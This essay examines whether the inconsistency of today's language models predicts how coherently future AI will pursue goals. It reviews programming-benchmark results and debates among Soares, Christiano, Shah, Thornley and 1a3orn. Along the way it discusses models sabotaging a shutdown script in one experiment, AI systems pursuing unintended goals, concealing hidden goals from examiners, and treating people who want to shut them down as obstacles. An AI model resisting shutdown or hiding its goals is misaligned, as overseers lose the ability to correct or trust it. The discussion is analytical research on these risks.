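# Does the incoherence of today's language models tell us how coherent later AI systems will be?

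## What does it mean to call a language model incoherent?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, often produce different results when given the same job twice. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 100 hard programming tasks, each a short request to change a large existing piece of software, and ran every model five times on each task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 earned full marks at least once on 25 tasks, but all five times on only one. On the other 24, it succeeded on some tries and failed on others, although the request, the software and the grading stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was steadier, earning full marks at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was in between, with 47 tasks at least once and 9 every time. Fable's average score doesn't show this variation,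 because lucky and unlucky tries cancel out and the average barely changes from one round of 100 tasks to the next.

Researchers disagree about what we can infer from such behaviour about later AI systems. Some worry that a system may learn a goal other than the one its developers trained it for, and then pursue that goal competently. Others reply that today's models hardly seem to pursue anything steadily enough for this to matter. Pessimists, meaning people who expect the problem to be hard, answer that the unsteadiness comes from limited ability. Long, hard tasks require a system to keep to a goal, they argue, so training it to succeed at those tasks will teach it to do so. Optimists, who expect the problem to be tractable, think that ability can keep growing through learned habits, each tied to certain situations, without those habits ever combining into one goal. If the pessimists are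 right, we learn little about future systems by watching a current one fail a task on its third try, whereas the optimists' view implies that such inconsistency may last.

### Models, runs and agents

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every fragment that might come next. Software then usually picks one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random choice is one reason the same prompt can lead to different answers. In a long task, a small early difference, such as which file to open first, can change everything that follows.

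Developers first pretrain a model by having it predict enormous quantities of text, while an algorithm adjusts its weights to improve the predictions. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored (for example, by a human rater or an automatic check that the code works), and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, attributes a growing share of recent progress to this later training and to extra computation at the time of use. Earlier gains came mostly from making models larger. The change matters to the dispute because reinforcement learning can reward a model for the end result of a long job, whereas pretraining rewards it only for predicting text.

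A run, or rollout, is one continuous episode of a model working from a given prompt. A later run of the same model normally starts from the same weights and has no information from the earlier one, unless someone passes on notes or a stored memory. An agent is a model that can act as well as answer. It acts through a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. In the programming tests, Fable 5.1 typically took 127 turns in a single run.

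*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) called the worry about unintended goals the inner alignment problem. The problem is to make sure that a system learns the goal its training scored it on. In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor one goal over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate skillfully to a red object instead of the door.

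Hubinger and colleagues were considering systems that search internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective the system represents. They assumed that such search would give a system coherent objectives. In a footnote they called this assumption reasonable, but added that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives and that the question needed more work. Much of the later argument is about this question.

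### Four senses of coherence

People use "coherent" for at least four properties.

*Persistence within a task* means keeping one target through a single run and returning to it after obstacles. A driver shows it by finding the bridge to the hospital closed and getting there by another road. An agent lacks it if it sets out to fix a bug, notices an untidy file and spends the rest of the run tidying. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, describes a related notion in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). Soares counts a system as "wanting" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside it. Soares suggests that we might start to say a blender wants to blend apples if it spat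 out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

*Consistency across repeats* means giving the same result when the same task is run again. A good kitchen scale, for example, shows the same weight when you put the same bag of flour on it twice. Fable 5.1 clearly lacked this consistency on the programming tasks, and the same pattern appears in other tests. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once in five tries, but only 12 of them every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency of outcome (whether the agent succeeds every time or fails every time) from consistency of route (whether it takes similar steps each time). Two runs can reach the same correct answer by different steps. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) treats repeating an identical prompt as a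 stricter test than rewording it, since an identical prompt gives the model no reason to change its answer.

*Consistency of preferences* means making choices that fit a single ranking of outcomes. This older sense of "coherence" comes from decision theory. A diner who picks soup over salad, salad over fish, and then fish over soup does not have consistent preferences. An agent with circular preferences like these might pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, but less money. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) discusses a line of thought that starts from such arguments and concludes that advanced AI will tend to act consistently in favour of certain outcomes.

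*Common aim across contexts* means pursuing the same end in separate runs with different prompts and tasks. Someone saving for a house might take extra shifts, cook at home and haggle over the phone bill, which are different activities that serve the same end. A language model would have a common aim if, for example, it tried to get more computing power while writing software, answering medical questions and booking flights. The aim could also be benign, such as telling the truth in all three tasks.

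### Variation without incoherence

A model can give differing answers for reasons other than incoherence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes two. One is ambiguity, where a question has several reasonable readings and different runs settle on different ones. The other is indifference, where the model has no preference but must name something, so a trivial cue decides the choice. The paper gives the example of an experiment in which models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work, which looked like self-preservation. The resistance largely disappeared when other researchers stated clearly in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

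Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions that leave little room for either excuse. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times and had a second model sort the answers into groups, such that no single agent could sincerely stand behind answers from different groups. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*, the spread is

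*H* = −Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* log *p<sub>k</sub>*

and *e<sup>H</sup>* can be read as the number of positions the model effectively holds. It equals 1 if all 20 answers agree and 2 if they split evenly between two groups. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. A version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained further on insecure code came out at about 2.4. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities over 20 tries.

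Claude Fable 5, one of the sixteen, is a close relative of the model that completed only one programming task reliably, yet it answers plain questions consistently. This result is limited evidence, since Graham and colleagues chose questions on which contradictions would be glaring, ran the models without a scaffold, and say that a low score does not show that a model is coherent. Models do sometimes give contradictory answers to ordinary questions. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), Claude 4.7 answered in one run that HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Still, models give stable answers to some questions.

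### How the senses come apart

A chess program has remarkable persistence within a task, steering the board towards checkmate whatever the opponent does. But it has no aim outside the game, and it does not try to arrange more games or stop anyone from closing the program. A person, by contrast, can hold the same values for decades and still answer a hard question differently on Monday and on Thursday. Another person might rank exercise above television every time a friend asks but spend every evening watching television, so even a perfectly consistent ranking may not reveal what someone will do.

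The programming results show the same kind of gap. Claude Opus 5.5 typically worked for 160 turns in a run, and 83% of its runs earned at least two-fifths of the available credit. It could hardly have done this without sticking to the request most of the time. Yet it fully solved only 9 tasks on every try, compared with 47 on at least one try. Most of this variation may come from the agent attempting the same thing each time and sometimes failing. We cannot tell from failure rates alone whether the agent failed at what it was asked to do or started pursuing a different goal.

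Perfect consistency across repeats is easy to achieve. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between tries (error-incoherence). *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique from early 2026, points out that a rock would count as extremely coherent on this measure, as would a broken model that always gives the same answer. One of the researchers behind the study replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name, and that the study did not cover other kinds of coherence relevant to alignment.

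### From one run to many

Pessimists argue first from persistence within a task. A system that wandered off at every obstacle would fail at long jobs, so a system that succeeds at them must keep returning to its target. Soares calls this connection almost tautological, and it is hard to dispute as a claim about single runs. But the danger Soares goes on to describe involves more than persistence within a single run. A system leaves training, takes on bigger problems, and turns out to pursue neither what its developers trained it for nor what its users asked for. If the prompt did not supply that target, the system must have brought it from training. If the target is also a lasting feature of the model, rather than an accident of one run, it must reappear under other prompts, which makes it a common aim across contexts.

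Optimists can accept the claim about single runs. In their view, the prompt sets a target, the model pursues it using learned habits, and the next prompt sets a different target. *Artificial Id* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent that works for days on an assigned objective and then stops from one with a drive that outlasts the task and shapes what it does next. Optimists therefore rely on the absence of a common aim across contexts. They can cite unstable preferences and varying answers as evidence, but varying answers are weak evidence at best, for the reason given in the archer example.

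Much of the dispute is about whether a model that pursues a consistent aim within one run would pursue the same aim in its other runs. Pessimists can argue that it might, because training on many different tasks could favour one general aim that helps in all of them, such as pleasing whatever grades the work. They can also argue that their case might not need this consistency across runs, because a single run could become so long, and control so much, that an unintended target within it would be dangerous whatever the model's other runs were doing.

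### Coherence and unintended goals

The incoherence of present models might be evidence about how coherent later systems will be, and about how likely they are to pursue goals that nobody intended. Arguments about AI risk often fail to separate these two questions. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher who later worked on the study with Hägele, distinguished AI systems that narrowly pursue the wrong goal from those that act in ways that serve no consistent goal. Sohl-Dickstein calls humans "a hot mess", and clever machines may be too. *Outer vs inner misalignment* likewise distinguishes a system that behaves incompetently in a new setting from one that competently does something undesirable there, and inner misalignment is a failure of the second kind. An agent that loses track of its work is not pursuing a goal of its own, though it is a nuisance and could be dangerous in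 a power station.

If later systems stay incoherent, one route to disaster looks less likely, but the systems still may not be safe. A commenter on the critique of the "hot mess" paper doubts that capable systems must become coherent, but thinks it is probably a mistake to treat that doubt as an argument against AI risk. The commenter compares humanity to an ant colony next to a more capable neighbour. Even if the neighbour is thoroughly disorganised, the ants' opinions about how things should be will not count for long if the neighbour has any of its own. This seems right, provided that the system has such opinions outside the tasks people give it, which is part of what optimists deny.

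Coherence also doesn't show that a system is misaligned. A maze agent that reliably heads for the door is as persistent as one that heads for red objects, but only one of them has an alignment problem. A reviewer of Soares's essay added that a system could, like a person, stubbornly pursue a long-term goal and also care about acting with integrity, and that its concern for integrity could be strong enough to override the goal when the two conflict.

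## Why would hard, long tasks require coherent pursuit of a goal?

Pessimists expect more competent systems to be more coherent because a system that got sidetracked by every obstacle would fail at long tasks, and developers are trying hard to build systems that succeed at them. Soares made this argument in 2023 in reply to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much and asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking machines would change their minds.

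### Soares's argument

Soares begins with tasks that models did badly at the time, such as a large, novel engineering project or a long book series with plenty of foreshadowing. Engineering projects in particular take place in a world too large for anyone to observe fully, and some of the problems will be ones nobody thought of.

Soares has argued elsewhere that even a clever planner can't feasibly think of everything beforehand. For example, a biologist whose next experiment depends on the result of the last would need a plan with an instruction for every possible series of results. Thirty experiments with two possible results each give more than a billion series. A surprising result may also force the biologist to rethink the subject, so the plan would have to include the rethinking for results that never come. It takes much less effort to look at each result as it arrives and then work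 out what to do.

So the system has to deal with obstacles as they come, and to succeed reliably it must return to the same target after each one. Soares calls this wanting in the behaviourist sense. It comes in degrees. The more a system's success depends on making and revising long plans, the more consistently it will steer things into particular states. Soares thinks it would be a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise", for an AI to master long tasks without more wanting of this kind.

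Soares's second claim, for which he admits giving even less argument, is that the target the system returns to need not be the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. Those wants led to descendants in the ancestral environment, and people kept wanting the same things after they invented birth control. Soares expects an AI's real target to be a similar tangle of things that correlated with success in training.

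Soares predicts only that the system will be stubborn, and a stubborn system can still be quite inconsistent in what it is stubborn about. People persistently pursue dinner without having a single goal in life, and a system with many different wants could pursue different goals on different occasions.

The danger, Soares warns, is that a system that excels at getting round obstacles will treat people who want to shut it down as one more obstacle. To such a system, "you're just another wrench". A later reviewer thought the essay's main insight was that investors and people worried about AI risk react differently to the same observation. An investor complains that language models can't found and run a company because they don't work doggedly towards distant goals, while someone worried about AI risk finds this reassuring. Fixing the investor's problem would remove that reassurance. The reviewer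 also complained that Soares ignores familiar ways to avoid the danger. Developers might, for example, design the system's goals so that treachery never looks attractive to it, or keep people in the loop and not build such autonomous systems at all, despite the commercial pressure to do so.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares make the case for general readers in "Learning to Want", the third chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its thesis, as summarised in their online *Resources for Chapter 3*, is that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make those AIs want things. Another supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, starts with a thermostat, which keeps a room within a narrow range of temperatures under varied conditions. This is a little like wanting, but a thermostat doesn't predict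 consequences, search through possible actions, learn from what happens or register surprise if its thermometer gets stuck.

The book also goes further than the essay in describing what training instils. Its second part follows an imaginary AI called Sable, and in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* Yudkowsky and Soares list tendencies that Sable picks up in training, such as pursuing knowledge and skill and never wasting a scarce resource. These tendencies would help with almost any task, so training on many tasks could strengthen them, and the model would carry them from one run to the next. They are closer to a common aim across contexts than anything in Soares's original argument. But this is a separate claim about training, and it doesn't follow from the need to get round obstacles. A model could also be thrifty in every run and still pursue only what each user had asked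 for.

### Coherence demanded by tasks

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment, argues that the need for coherence comes from tasks rather than from the nature of minds. A complicated job takes many actions, perhaps in several fields and over a long time, and whatever carries it out has to direct all of them at finishing the job. The more numerous and varied the actions, and the longer they take, the more the process resembles an agent with the job as its goal. Ruthenis concludes that any system that does complicated, useful work without changing course every few minutes is coherent. Ruthenis adds that developers are building such systems on purpose, since they all want longer time horizons.

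This version is easier to defend because it doesn't require the coherence to be in the model itself. Generations of masons could build a cathedral according to a plan, even though most of them never saw it finished. Similarly, a model together with its scaffold, its notes and the people who check its work might keep to a long task. But if the whole process supplies the coherence, we learn less from a finished task about any aim in the model's weights.

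Ruthenis argues, more speculatively, that minds will become coherent too. On this view, when a mind has many competing habits, the ones that plan ahead will have the most influence on its distant future. They will try to control the short-sighted habits and bargain with each other. The writer Ruthenis was answering replied that data and surroundings usually shape a mind more than its present state does, and that surroundings may reward short-term habits or turn other habits against long-term ones that try to take control. This reply seems right for current language models, because an algorithm run by the developer changes their weights. It would be weaker for a system that could direct its own training.

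Even a very demanding task does not require every kind of coherence. A researcher in the same discussion gave the example of an AI that has to work towards a goal for a long time while other agents try to trick it into emptying its bank account. It needs to resist them, but it doesn't need to keep a secret from an examiner who controls everything it reads. The researcher, who works on models trained to deny knowing some fact, guesses that an examiner can usually get the fact out of them and sees no reason for smarter models to do much better. But a system would need something like this ability to keep secrets in order to never admit to a hidden goal.

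### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose that a task consists of separate steps, that each step goes right 99% of the time, and that one lasting mistake makes the whole task fail. A task of 100 steps then succeeds with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. If the system catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting mistake, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, the same as a task of 100 steps without repairs.

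If *q* is the chance of an error at each step, *r* the share of errors that the system repairs, and *n* the number of steps, then

chance of success = [1 − *q*(1 − *r*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

With *q* fixed at 1%, this gives:

| Steps | Errors repaired | Lasting mistakes expected | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | none | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 9 in 10 | 1 | 37% |
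| 10,000 | 9 in 10 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 99 in 100 | 1 | 37% |

Real tasks are messier, since errors come in clusters, many do no harm, and a repair can introduce a new fault. But the pattern is still a useful guide. To handle a task ten times as long equally well, a system must leave a tenth as many lasting mistakes per step, either by making fewer errors or by repairing more of them. Greater care is not enough for the obstacles Soares has in mind, because they can arise even when the system has made no mistake, as when a driver finds a bridge closed.

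An agent can correct its errors only if it has a fixed standard for recognising them, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. Suppose an agent is fixing a bug and at step 300 starts to treat tidying the files as its job. Its ordinary checks won't catch the change, because it now checks its work against the wrong goal. They can even do harm, since it will "repair" whatever gets in the way of tidying. If an agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently losing its goal at each step, it would finish only 37% of 1,000-step tasks, even if everything else went perfectly. This calculation supports the pessimists, as long as their claim is about persistence within a task.

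But the standard can come from outside the model. In an agent's loop, the user's request normally stays in the text that the model reads before each step, so the model can keep returning to the request over a thousand steps without having a lasting goal of its own.

Many systems that nobody would call ambitious also correct their errors. When one computer sends another a file over the internet, it typically resends any piece whose arrival the other computer hasn't confirmed. The transfer continues despite lost data and blocked routes, and it ends when the whole file has arrived. The same formula applies to a file transfer, a helpful assistant and an AI plotting to take over a power station. It has no term for what a system does after the task is over, or for whether two runs share a goal.

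### Intelligence times coherence

Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 "hot mess" essay suggested that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, so a superintelligent machine might not pursue any goal very consistently. One commenter replied that the classic arguments about AI risk still hold if "intelligence" is replaced with "general competence", defined as intelligence multiplied by coherence. Developers train for general competence because customers have little use for an intelligent system that doesn't stay on task. Less coherent systems would struggle to take over the world, but they would also struggle to compete in the marketplace, and perhaps even in training.

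If competence is intelligence times coherence, the pessimists' claim is only partly true by definition. A system with zero coherence can't be competent, but competence can rise while coherence stays the same. A system with intelligence 10 and coherence 0.5 has competence 5. If its intelligence doubles, its competence doubles too, though it is no more coherent. If coherence also has a ceiling, as "always sticks to the target" suggests, then beyond a certain point competence can grow only through greater intelligence.

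To conclude that coherence will rise, we need evidence about which of the two is easier to improve and how much incoherence customers will tolerate. The commenter's remark about the marketplace is a reasonable attempt to answer these questions for persistence within a task, since people pay to have jobs finished. It is less convincing for a common aim across contexts, because a customer who orders a spreadsheet gains nothing if the model pursues the same goal of its own in other customers' work.

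The same commenter expected early advanced AIs to be about as messy as humans, and rejected the idea that most work on AI risk assumes otherwise. Another reply, much like the ant colony comparison, pointed out that an amoeba is by some measures more coherent than a person, but people kill millions of amoebas when they pour bleach down the drain. This is a strong argument against taking incoherence as proof of safety, but it is not a reason to expect the incoherence to go away.

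### Money-pump arguments

Soares's argument is easy to confuse with an older one about preferences. The older one starts from agents with circular preferences, like the diner choosing between soup, salad and fish. Philosophers call a series of swaps that drains such an agent's money a money pump. A common version of the argument runs as follows. Mathematical theorems show that an agent will be open to such losses unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. To do that is to give every outcome *i* a number *u<sub>i</sub>*, its utility, and to choose the option with the highest average

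*EU* = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>*

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of outcome *i*. A sufficiently advanced AI will avoid needless losses, so it will act as if it maximised expected utility. Writers often go on to conclude that it will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the final step of this argument. Any agent can be described as maximising utility perfectly. We list what it does in each situation, including everything that has happened up to then, and assign a utility of 1 each time it does what is on the list and 0 otherwise. (A co-author of an earlier paper with a similar construction added that the first departure from the list should forfeit all later utility, because otherwise the agent might depart once to collect more afterwards.)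 A robot that only twitches maximises the utility of twitching exactly as it does, and nobody can pump money out of it. Saying that a system maximises expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour, so we can't infer from it that the system has goals in the ordinary sense.

The construction works because the utilities attach to whole histories of the world, including the agent's own actions. If they attached only to how the world ends up, trading in circles would be a waste. One critic accused Shah of missing the point for this reason, arguing that reinforcement learning usually scores later outcomes and so would remove any preference for going in circles. Another participant replied that the argument has two parts. The first must show that an agent cares about outcomes, and the second that a highly competent agent of this kind will be dangerous. Training on outcomes may well establish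 the first part, but that conclusion would then rest on the training rather than on the theorem. Shah agrees that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and denies only that this follows from the mathematics.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step. He argues that none of the theorems people cite shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's choices fit the formula above if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, none of which is about exploitation. One condition, completeness, requires that the agent either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Thornley imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who was exactly indifferent would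 take the egg if it came with an extra dollar. But many people would still be torn, so their preferences are incomplete.

An agent with such a gap can avoid money pumps without ever acting against a preference, provided its other preferences are in order and it can foresee the trades. It can do this by following Thornley's rule of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose an agent can keep an egg and a dollar, or give them up and then choose between the album and the egg alone. It doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, so it may give them up. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so without the rule it may then take the egg, having lost a dollar for nothing. If it follows the rule, it takes the album instead.

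Critics answered that the theorems are real and concern a kind of coherence, whatever Thornley calls them, but this dispute is mostly about a word. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the underlying claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general. Grace defends a weaker claim against Shah, that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. One possible mechanism, raised in the discussion of Shah's essay, is that a part of a system that already pursues a goal may remove habits that get in its way. Shah thought this seemed right, but noted that a proof would need an assumption about the rest of the system. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, grants in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

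Soares's argument doesn't depend on any of this, because it is about persistence within a task, whereas money pumps concern consistency of preferences. An agent can have either without the other. The twitching robot can't be exploited, but it will never build a bridge. A salesperson with circular preferences among pizzas may still pursue a contract through six months of setbacks and win it. So Shah and Thornley can both be right even if long tasks require persistence. But Soares's argument rests on claims about the world, so pessimists can't treat it as having the certainty of a theorem.

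### Objections to Soares

Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense, but thought that Soares had overstated the link with long tasks. Language models already return to a target after obstacles. If you ask one how to achieve something and then tell it what went wrong, it will suggest a way round. People who say that these models don't want things have never denied this. They mean that the models don't seem to have aims that persist over time or that concern their own training. Arguments about AI risk depend on aims that people can't control or test for, but a user can change a prompted model's aim by changing the prompt. Christiano therefore accused Soares of shifting between two meanings of "want".

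Christiano also asked which tasks an AI would be unable to do until it wanted things, and doubted that foreshadowing was one. An author can decide what will happen, make a note of it, and plant hints while writing the earlier chapters, and none of these steps requires great tenacity. Christiano instead expects danger from systems that earn high reward in many different contexts, because they are particularly likely to want reward or something that regularly goes with it. That tendency should grow with general competence rather than with task length in particular, so every new model gives some evidence about it.

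One defender of Soares replied that a definition of wanting shouldn't include that people can't control it. The defender proposed first establishing that success at long tasks goes with wanting, and then asking whether the wants will be visible and controllable. This order is sensible and preserves the claim in Soares's title, but it also concedes most of Christiano's point, since developers hope to build a system that visibly wants what its user wants.

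Others brought up a system that only answers questions. Each morning you might tell it what happened yesterday and ask which action would now help your project most. The project survives its setbacks, though the system may have no goal beyond giving a good answer. Soares had argued that such an "oracle" can respond to a hard problem in only a few ways. It can be useless, because it fails to find a plan or runs out of time and memory. It can propose a plan that includes running some other reasoner, which people must then align. Or it can ask for new observations and recommend one step at a time. Its users are then carrying out the decisions of a system they can't check, and Soares warned that calling it an oracle would only reassure them.

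This is a fair warning about relying on advice that nobody understands, but it doesn't show that the adviser has a goal of its own. One commenter on Soares's essay imagined training an AI for six-month projects by having a person judge each hour's work on how promising it looked. Such an AI might learn to care only about the judge's opinion of the past hour's work. It might also perform worse than an AI trained on final results, and developers might not accept a large loss in performance. But results from six-month projects are slow and expensive to collect, and the commenter noted that training on final results would be expensive even for two-hour tasks.

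The same commenter described agents that want only to do what they are prompted to do. In the agents of 2023, people wrote the prompts and scaffolds, and could read the intermediate goals in the model's written reasoning. The commenter compared such an agent to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting the work towards a distant goal, which the company can reach without the employee ever caring about it. Soares's defender agreed that this arrangement would be very safe if it lasted. Both sides also accepted that this safety might disappear if most of an agent's ability came from large amounts of reinforcement learning instead of imitation of people and hand-built scaffolds. Developers have since moved in that direction. This doesn't refute the objection, but its supporters can no longer rely on how the agents of 2023 were built, and need evidence about what the newer training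 has taught.

### Which steps hold

The first steps of Soares's argument are sound for tasks that are hard as well as long. Copying out ten thousand pages takes a long time but brings few surprises, so a simple routine with good error checking might manage it. But nobody can write the full plan for a novel engineering project in advance, so whatever completes the project must keep noticing that things have gone wrong and return to the same goal. Soares defines wanting as this kind of behavior, so that step holds too, provided that "whatever completes the project" may include the prompt, the scaffold and the people involved.

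Even if the whole system pursues a target, the model may have read that target in its instructions, so pessimists must also show that training put a target into the weights. To claim that this target differs from the intended one, they need another premise about how training generalises. Human evolution shows that such a mismatch can happen, but it is one case, and evolution had no developers watching for the problem. To claim that the same target would reappear in other runs, pessimists must also show that training on varied tasks favours one shared target over many local ones.

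To resist shutdown, a system must also understand that someone may stop it, have a goal that stopping would frustrate, and lack any stronger commitment, such as one to obey the people in charge. Soares may be right about all of this, but the difficulty of long tasks doesn't establish it. An agent told to finish a report and to stop whenever its user says so can work relentlessly on the report and still stop when told.

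## How could capability keep growing without a single goal?

An agent can be capable and persistent without having any aim beyond its current task. For example, it might work relentlessly on a report but still stop when told. Optimists think far more capable systems could be like this too. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn makes this case, while warning that the argument isn't conclusive. 1a3orn doubts that the push for highly capable AI will inevitably produce highly coherent AI, meaning systems that have no conflicting drives and act for the same purposes at all times. Coherence in this sense requires both consistent preferences and a common aim across contexts, which is much more than persistence within a task.

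### Learning about the world and changing oneself

1a3orn argues that people become more capable and more coherent through different activities. Someone who wants more power to act in the world might earn money, take courses or befriend powerful people, while someone who wants to become more coherent might take a long walk to think about what they have really wanted over the years, or try very different things to see if they like them. Becoming capable mostly means learning about the world, whereas becoming coherent means learning about oneself and then changing what one finds. A mind with limited computing power has to divide its effort between the two, and some people spend their whole lives seeking inner harmony and accomplish little else. 1a3orn expects this trade-off to hold even for a system with a hundred times the computing power of current AI, because the world will still be far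 larger than the system.

Minds also acquire habits before they can examine them. Children imitate adults and respond to rewards for years before they can reflect on their behavior, and a language model's training is similar. In 1a3orn's view, the result is a tangle of context-bound heuristics that even the mind using them can't inspect, which is why adults still wonder why they act as they do. The heuristics had to come first because the ability to reflect depends on them.

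Several readers disagreed. One thought that coherence mostly means not taking an action when another available action would get you more of everything you want. By that standard, most effective people are coherent most of the time. Another pointed to San Francisco start-up founders, who are as keen on meditation and psychedelics as on power. 1a3orn replied that such people become capable first and then pursue coherence because it is pleasant, and that those who tried the reverse, such as the esoteric thinkers of earlier centuries, gained little from it except something to sell.

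Neither side's anecdotes prove much about AI, and the comparison with people is imperfect because a person has to sort out their own habits, while a developer's algorithm can change a model's weights without the model understanding itself. If two habits conflict and the conflict lowers the model's score, training can remove the conflict without the model spending effort on reflection. The trade-off between learning and self-improvement therefore limits a trained model less than it limits a person.

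The distinction between self and world is also less clear when an AI does AI research, because it is studying systems like itself. One reader imagined a model that learns of a surprising new result about how language models acquire traits from each other. The model would be a better researcher if it checked which of its earlier beliefs about systems like itself the result had overturned. This is a good reason to expect more consistent beliefs, but a weaker reason to expect a single goal, since a physicist can have a unified theory of matter without having a single goal in life.

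A participant in the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* proposed a distinction that removes some of the disagreement. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to put many things together, and "relative coherence" is how well the parts work together compared with how well they could after some small rearrangements. A growing company can easily gain absolute coherence while losing relative coherence. Google is far more capable than it was when it had fewer than ten employees, but its parts probably work together less well. Long tasks require absolute coherence, and 1a3orn doubts that growing capability brings relative coherence.

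### One software task

1a3orn thought a pessimist's best reply would be to expect coherent processes instead of coherent minds. Ruthenis's argument from tasks leads to the same conclusion. Each run of a language model might pursue a goal even if the model's weights never come to contain one. 1a3orn found this more plausible, and thought it would be good news, because many accounts of AI risk place the dangerous goal in the weights.

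A programming job shows how capability could keep growing without a single goal. Hägele and colleagues tested agents on problems users had reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The agents had tools for reading and changing the software, and their success was measured with unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour. Suppose the software is a calendar, and a user has complained that some meetings appear an hour early after the clocks change.

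The scaffold puts the complaint into the prompt and asks for a fix, so the goal comes from outside the model. A complaint about clocks triggers the habit of looking for the code that handles time zones, which the model picked up from a lot of other people's programming. The model finds that code, changes a line and runs the calendar's 200 tests. Four fail, all involving weekly meetings. A failed test triggers another habit, reading the error message and going to the line it mentions.

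After a few hours, the record of the work is too long for the model to read at once, so the model records in a file that single meetings now work, weekly ones don't, and one approach failed. The scaffold clears the old text, and the model continues from these notes and the original complaint. When every test passes, the model reports this and stops. In the next run, a different customer might ask for the old, wrong times back because their other software relies on them, and a model with the same weights would put as much effort into undoing the fix as it had put into making it.

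In each run, the model wants something in Soares's behaviourist sense, but the target changes when someone swaps the prompt. Without the tests, the four faults would probably remain, and without the notes, the model might repeat a failed approach. Capability could grow a good deal through a larger stock of habits, more exact triggers and better notes, none of which requires a goal that lasts from one run to the next.

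The example favors the optimists' case more than many jobs would, because someone had already written the tests. In a truly new project, the agent must itself work out what would count as success and how to break the problem into parts. A commenter on the critique of the "hot mess" paper argued that a system without this skill could surpass most people at most tasks and still be unable to solve new problems, and that developers want the ability it lacks. Such work demands a lot of the model, but the parts can still serve whatever the prompt asked for.

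Some habits may be so general that they depend little on context and begin to look like a common aim. "Look for the code that handles time zones" is useful only in certain situations, but "do whatever makes the tests pass" is useful in nearly all programming jobs. 1a3orn observes that models don't try to obtain more tasks, as they might if they liked completing them. Another participant answered that experiments on two models had found preferences that extend beyond the current run. Settling whether models have such an aim requires evidence about what training teaches.

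### Personas instead of a fixed goal

Nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer, had questioned the idea of a single goal in *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*. In a familiar picture of advanced AI, the system has many abilities, such as working out what people are thinking or finding simple explanations for what it observes, and a "wrapper" that directs them all towards one final goal. The system does things well because of these abilities, but nothing it learns by using them can change the goal. Nostalgebraist asks why we should assume this picture, and especially the fixed goal. An agent that already had a fixed goal would have a reason to protect it, but this doesn't explain how the agent came to have one.

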